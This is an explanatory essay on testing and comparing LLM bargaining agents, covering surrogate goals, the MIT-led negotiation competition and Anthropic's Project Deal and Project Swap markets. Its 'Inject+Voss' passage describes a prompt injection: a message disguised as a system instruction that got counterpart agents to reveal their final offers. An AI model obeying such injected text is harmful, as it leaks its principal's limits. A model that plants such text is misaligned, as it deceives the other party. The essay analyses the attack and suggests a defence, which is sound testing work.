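Alice will switch only if she believes that Bob's agent really cares about the surrogate. Bob could show her the instructions for the three-step procedure, but she would have to trust that his agent runs them and the model follows them faithfully. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that a surrogate goal might still be easier to verify than a renegotiating program, because a counterpart would need to check only that the agent's goal had changed, not how it would have bargained otherwise.

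Making conflict less harmful can also lead agents to demand more, as insurance can make people careless. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, an agent demands 60% of a resource but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that its counterpart wouldn't take part in a safe improvement. If the counterpart refuses, the higher demand makes a real conflict more likely. Counterparts may therefore insist on evidence that an agent's demands are no higher than they would have been without the safe improvement.

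This could make timing important. An agent that already has a surrogate goal cares about threats against the surrogate, so it has a reason to keep its demands moderate. If Bob sets the demands before giving his agent the surrogate goal, he has less reason to keep them moderate, because he knows the threats won't hurt him. The hasty commitments that worry Kokotajlo could therefore rule out a surrogate goal later. A well-meant safety rule that forbids an AI system from changing its goals without human approval could do the same, if the system needs a surrogate goal when no human is available.

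The principals also have to agree on which improvement to use. In Chicken with Concede, they could use transfers to add 2 to all of the first driver's payoffs, add 2 to all of the second driver's, or add 1 to both. Each option is safe, but the drivers prefer different ones. Principals with different ideas of fairness can disagree about this as easily as about anything else. In the random games where both players could gain but preferred different token games with transfers, a player got on average only 9% of its largest possible gain if the other's favourite was used. With new instructions and no transfers, it got 46%, and such conflicts were much rarer. If the principals can't agree on an improvement, their agents play the original game and still risk a crash.

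## Testing bargaining agents built on language models

Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will bargain, so a designer who wants to know whether two agents will reach a deal has to run them and count how often they do. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition between agents built on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. At the prices and message lengths it reports, a thousand negotiations over a rental contract cost only about $1.55. Deciding what to measure is harder than running the tests, because an agent can do well on one measure while losing its principal money.

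### A test procedure

Before any bargaining, the designer should check that the agent knows what its principal wants. The principal privately ranks some possible agreements, the agent ranks the same ones, and the designer counts how many pairs they put in the same order. The agent also needs the right walk-away value, the point below which the principal would prefer its best alternative to a deal. If the principal could sell an item to a dealer for $50, the agent should refuse $49 from another buyer and accept $51 if that is the best offer available. Some test cases should have no price that suits both sides, because if every case allowed a deal, an agent that agreed to everything would have a perfect agreement rate.

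The designer must next choose the agent's counterparts. Testing the agent against copies of itself shows whether it can reach a deal at all, but the copies' success may depend on a habit that outsiders don't share, like the robots that always swerve to the same side. The designer therefore also needs agents built by other people, preferably on other companies' models. Finally, the agent should face adversaries that can study it, meet it many times and try anything, including hiding false instructions in their messages. The amount an adversary takes is only a lower limit on the agent's exploitability, because a better adversary might take more.

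The designer should record the agreement rate, the joint gain, the agent's share of that gain and the agent's exploitability separately. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $50 and a buyer will pay no more than $150. Any deal between them then creates a joint gain of $100, and failing to agree creates none.

| Agent | Deals | Own gain per deal | Own gain per negotiation | Joint gain per negotiation |
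|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 50 | $70 | $35.00 | $50 |
| Moderate | 80 | $55 | $44.00 | $80 |
| Soft | 96 | $45 | $43.20 | $96 |

A designer who looks only at completed deals would choose the hard agent, even though it earns its principal the least. It would have to close 63 deals instead of 50 to match the moderate agent. The moderate and soft agents earn almost the same, so the choice between them may depend on how easily each can be exploited. If an adversary finds that the soft agent concedes to anyone who repeats an offer three times, and uses this to buy at $55 every time, the agent's gain falls from $43.20 to $5.

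An agent can bargain well even with a low agreement rate. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared 216 people with language models and with statistical agents that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The statistical agents gained the most, although the other players often rejected their aggressive offers. In a game with several players and repeated chances to trade, a rejected offer probably does little to reduce an agent's total gain.

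With these measurements in place, the designer can change the model, the instructions or the protocol one at a time, while keeping the counterparts and scenarios the same. Small differences take many trials to detect. If one version reaches a deal 80% of the time and another 85%, the designer needs about 900 independent negotiations with each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The designer should then repeat the whole test on the better version, because instructions that help a weak model may not help a strong one.

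### The MIT-led competition

Vaccaro and colleagues modelled their competition on the repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. In the competition, 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini with a setting that kept its answers fairly predictable, so the agents differed only in their instructions. The study appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in *PNAS* in 2026.

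The preliminary round had 254 agents bargaining over the price of a used table. The final had 197 agents and three scenarios: the price of a chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. In both rounds, each agent met every other agent twice in each scenario, for a total of 180,098 negotiations. In the price scenarios, one side's gain was the other's loss, and failing to agree earned nothing. The contracts covered several issues that the two sides valued differently, so both could gain by trading concessions. An agent could earn up to 3,500 points from a contract and got 500 if the talks failed.

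Vaccaro and colleagues scored agents on the value they claimed for themselves, the joint value they created, the impression they left on their counterparts and the number of messages they needed. They had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance, qualities an agent can combine. Warmth meant being friendly and showing an understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own interests.

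The effects depended on whether failed negotiations counted.

| | All negotiations | Completed deals only |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer agents | claimed more value and created more joint value | earned fewer points from contracts, with no clear effect on joint value |
| More dominant agents | claimed more value in price negotiations, with no clear effect on joint value | claimed more value in both price and contract negotiations |

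The competition's results follow the same pattern as the table of three sellers. Warm agents got slightly worse terms when they reached a deal, but they did better overall because they reached more deals. Dominant agents got better terms but failed to reach a deal more often. In the price negotiations, dominance still improved results after the failures were counted, so the competition does not show that firmness is a mistake.

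In the transcripts, warm agents asked more questions, thanked their counterparts more often and used more positive language. Each of these behaviors was associated with a higher chance of agreement, which may explain how warmth worked. Dominant agents had longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal.

But warmth was not randomly assigned, and people who write warm instructions may also be better negotiators. The main analysis accounted only for warmth and dominance. With this many negotiations, even a small effect can be statistically significant. A designer could test the claim directly by adding a warm paragraph to otherwise identical instructions and running both versions.

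According to MIT's press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026), one entry, an agent called "The Art of the Deal", was instructed to use "ruthless tactics" and ignore fairness. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value even for itself. Another entry, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned from listening to get as much as it could. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and leaving a good impression.

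The overall winner, "NegoMate", prepared before it negotiated, following instructions to work through its role and objectives, how much each issue mattered, and the terms at which it should walk away. It appears to be the agent that Vaccaro and colleagues describe as earning the most points from contracts. That agent also considered what its counterpart might want, compared several strategies, and hid all this reasoning from the other side. It ranked in the 99th percentile for joint value and made the second-best impression of any agent. Most of this preparation is standard advice for human negotiators, who often lack the time to follow it.

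An agent called "Inject+Voss" came closest to the adversary that a test needs. It sent its counterpart a message that looked like an instruction from the system running the negotiation. In it, the agent asked for three offers, from the counterpart's opening offer to its final one, and promised that the answers would stay private. The agent then held out for terms as good as those it had extracted, answering anything worse with "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from the negotiation coach Chris Voss. It was among the best agents at claiming value.

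Counterparts' ratings put Inject+Voss in the bottom 12% for impressions, which lowered its overall rank. Whether that matters depends on the principal. Someone selling one chair to a stranger loses nothing by leaving a bad impression, so in a sale like that the overall ranking understates how dangerous the agent is as an opponent. The ratings also came from AI agents, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with people's own in a validation study, so they are a rough guide to how a person would feel.

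### A market with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents with possessions that people wanted to sell. In December 2025, 69 employees in Anthropic's San Francisco office each spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, the company's language model, what they would sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers and haggled on Slack, with no fixed protocol and no further help from people. In the run whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

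Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the real one, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Because those two runs assigned models at random, the comparison between models is stronger evidence than the competition's comparison between warm and cold instructions.

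For the same item, an Opus seller got an average of $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. One broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and for $38 when Haiku did. Participants also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them.

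When an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, the average price was $24.18, compared with $18.63 between two Opus agents. That gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model on the price of the same item, so some of it probably comes from differences in the items traded. Anthropic also cautions that agents chose their own trading partners, so the estimates would be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

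The price advantage is mostly a transfer from one participant to another. If a seller and a buyer both switched from Haiku to Opus, the two estimates imply that the price would rise by only 23 cents. Each participant therefore has a reason to pay for a stronger agent, even if all of them would be about as well off with weaker ones. The extra deals might be a net gain, but some may be deals that participants with Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The real run, in which everyone had Opus, produced slightly fewer deals than the average of the other three runs.

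Participants didn't seem to notice when they had the weaker agent. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank the results of all four runs without telling them which models were involved. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time.

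With only 28 people, the ranking could easily miss a modest preference for Opus, and a few dollars are easy to overlook when the bundles of goods differ. The fairness ratings are more troubling for a designer, because a seller who gets $38 for a broken bike can't know that another agent would have got $65, and may be satisfied with the deal. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor substitute for measuring the agent's share.

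### Trading books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

Participants also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how well each agent knew its principal's preferences. After a chat of about five minutes, an agent's ranking agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for a random ranking. That is about 27 of the 45 pairs instead of about 22. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. But if the swaps on offer resemble those pairs and an agent accepts every swap it thinks is an improvement, about two in five of the swaps it accepts will leave its principal with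 a book they like less.

The agents traded well with the information they had, and Anthropic attributes the market's shortcomings mostly to how little they knew about the participants they represented. Better negotiation can't fix this, because an agent that misunderstands what its participant wants would only become more effective at getting the wrong item. Interviewing participants for longer, or letting them approve trades, would address the problem more directly.

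The researchers then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did.

### Whether instructions matter

Results from the competition and the two markets seem to conflict on how much instructions matter. Instructions separated winners from losers in the competition, but in Project Deal, Anthropic found no statistically significant benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively. Anthropic notes that this finding is somewhat in tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies do affect how their agents perform.

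Much of the conflict arises because the trials varied different things. The competition used one model, so any differences between agents came from their instructions or from chance. It can't show whether instructions matter more or less than the model. Project Deal compared the strongest and weakest models that Anthropic then offered, but the instructions varied only as much as 69 colleagues happened to make them.

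The instructions also differed in kind. Competitors spent days writing and testing complete strategies, and the best ones told the agent how to prepare, what to hide and when to walk away. Participants in Project Deal mostly described a style. One wanted his agent to lowball at first, another wanted to seem nice to his coworkers, and a third asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck. Claude played the cowboy enthusiastically, so the agents were clearly following instructions, but tone may have little effect on price.

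Some instructions in Project Deal may have helped sellers get higher prices. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more for the items they sold. Anthropic discounts this difference because these sellers had also set asking prices about $26 higher. But an asking price is also an instruction, and setting a high one may have been the useful part of being aggressive. Alternatively, the sellers may have had better things to sell. The experiment can't separate these explanations because participants chose their own asking prices.

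Project Deal was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Aggressive buyers paid an estimated 56 cents more than others, but the reported p-value of 0.778 implies a 95% interval from about $3.30 less to about $4.50 more. An aggressive instruction could therefore have saved buyers as much as having Opus did, and the experiment would probably not have detected it.

Project Swap provides the best evidence on whether the model or the instructions matter more, because the researchers varied both on the same trading floors. Its result still depends on how much the models differed and how good the instructions were. A principal choosing between two frontier models might gain more from careful instructions than from switching models. Liang and Xu's supply-contract study gives some support for this, since changing the patience stated in the prompt changed what a principal earned with the same model.

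### Separating the assumptions that fail

A language-model agent may bargain badly because it is wrong about its principal's payoffs, responds poorly to its counterpart, or follows a convention that the counterpart doesn't share. These causes can look the same in a transcript. Suppose a seller's agent accepts $35 for something its principal wouldn't sell below $40. If the agent believed the limit was $30, it may have bargained well given that belief. If it knew the limit was $40, it made a mistake that no rational player would make. The designer can tell which happened by stating the limit plainly and running the negotiation again.

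Game theory takes the payoffs as given, so an agent that doesn't know them has a problem before it can apply the theory. Not knowing the payoffs seems to have been the main problem in Project Swap. In Project Deal, one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. How much he likes the snowboard doesn't establish how much a second one is worth to him, though Anthropic treats the purchase partly as an uncanny insight into his taste.

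To test how well an agent responds to a counterpart, the designer needs to know the best response to that counterpart. Suppose the agent is selling an item that costs it $20, and a scripted buyer accepts any price up to a secret limit, equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100. Asking $60 succeeds 40% of the time and earns $16 on average, which is the most any price can earn. Asking $40 or $80 earns $12 on average. If the agent knows all this and keeps asking $80, it gives up an average of $4 per negotiation, and the designer can measure that loss without guessing what the agent believes about the buyer.

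In game theory, regret is how much less a player earned than it would have earned from the best single action in hindsight. *Agentic markets* describes recent work that evaluates language models by their regret in repeated games. It also warns that these models don't necessarily play equilibrium strategies and that their performance depends heavily on the prompt and the environment.

Language models depart most clearly from best response in how they handle bargaining power. *LLM Rationalis?* compares people with four language models, including in six scenarios where one side has the stronger position. People adjusted their offers to the situation. The models tended to start at one extreme of the range of possible agreements and aim for a fixed point regardless of their leverage, so a principal who uses such an agent gets no benefit from a strong position.

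The counterparts that revealed their final offer to Inject+Voss made a different kind of mistake. They knew their own limits, and the message gave them no reason to disclose anything, but they couldn't tell an opponent's move from an instruction from their principal's side. Game theory has no term for this error because it assumes that players always know which moves are their own. One defence would be to keep the walk-away value out of the model's input and give it only to a checking program like the one Liang and Xu recommend.

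The walkouts that hurt "The Art of the Deal" are harder to classify as rational or irrational. In a single negotiation, a rational agent accepts any final offer that beats its alternative, however rude the other side has been. If the ruthless agent's offers met that standard, the agents that left were not maximising their payoffs. But if agents are known to walk away from ruthless tactics, designers have a reason not to use them, just as responders who refuse unfair offers in the ultimatum game give proposers a reason to offer more.

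The benefits of warmth raise the same question, because saying thank you doesn't change anyone's payoffs. A warm agent might learn more by asking questions, which would help any negotiator find better trades. Its friendliness might also signal that it will make concessions, which is consistent with warm agents earning fewer points per contract. Or GPT-4o-mini may have learned from its training text that polite conversations end in agreement. In that case, two agents built on it share a convention, and a counterpart built on another model might not respond the same way.

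The competition's results can't show which of these explanations is right, because all its agents ran on the same model. Project Deal used only two models, both from the same developer. To detect a shared convention, a designer can build a cross-play matrix whose rows and columns are models from different companies, and give every agent the same instructions and full knowledge of its payoffs. If agents do well when paired with the same model but badly with others, a shared convention is the likely cause.

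### Larger stakes and repeated dealings

Few people would pay a specialist to attack an agent selling a $12 item. The participants in Project Deal were colleagues with $100 each, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. The MIT competitors played for recognition, training and admission to a conference. In a negotiation over a contract worth millions, the other side could afford thousands of practice runs against a copy of the agent's model, and the agent might face many attacks like Inject+Voss at once. Writing a larger dollar amount in the prompt would test how the model responds to that amount, but it wouldn't recreate those attacks.

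None of these trials let an agent commit to carrying out a threat. The worst an agent could do to another was walk away, which left both with their alternatives to a deal. The results therefore provide little evidence about games like Chicken. The surrogate-goal experiments did present models with threats, but no opponent chose what to threaten.

Long relationships could change the value of both warmth and ruthlessness. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only single encounters, and they suggest that trust from an early meeting might make warmth more valuable later. But a counterpart that remembers earlier meetings could also learn that a warm agent gives way, and then ask for more each time. A supplier that sells to the same firm every month needs a test in which the agents remember earlier contracts.

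The populations were also fixed. Competitors could revise their instructions after the preliminary round, but nobody could respond to the final results. This matters because an agent's rank depends on who else entered. Suppose hard and soft agents bargain over gains of $100, with these average gains for the row agent, counting failures as zero:

| | Against a hard agent | Against a soft agent |
|---|---|---|
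| Hard | $10 | $63 |
| Soft | $27 | $48 |

If 70% of the entrants are soft, hard agents average about $47 and soft agents about $42, so a hard agent wins the competition. If only 30% are soft, soft agents average about $33 and hard agents about $26. Designers who copy the winner change the mix of agents, which can reverse the result. This is Chicken again, and the two types do equally well when about 53% of agents are soft. Everyone then averages about $38, although a population of only soft agents would average $48. A competition could test for this by publishing the results after each round and letting the designers enter again until the mix of agents settles.
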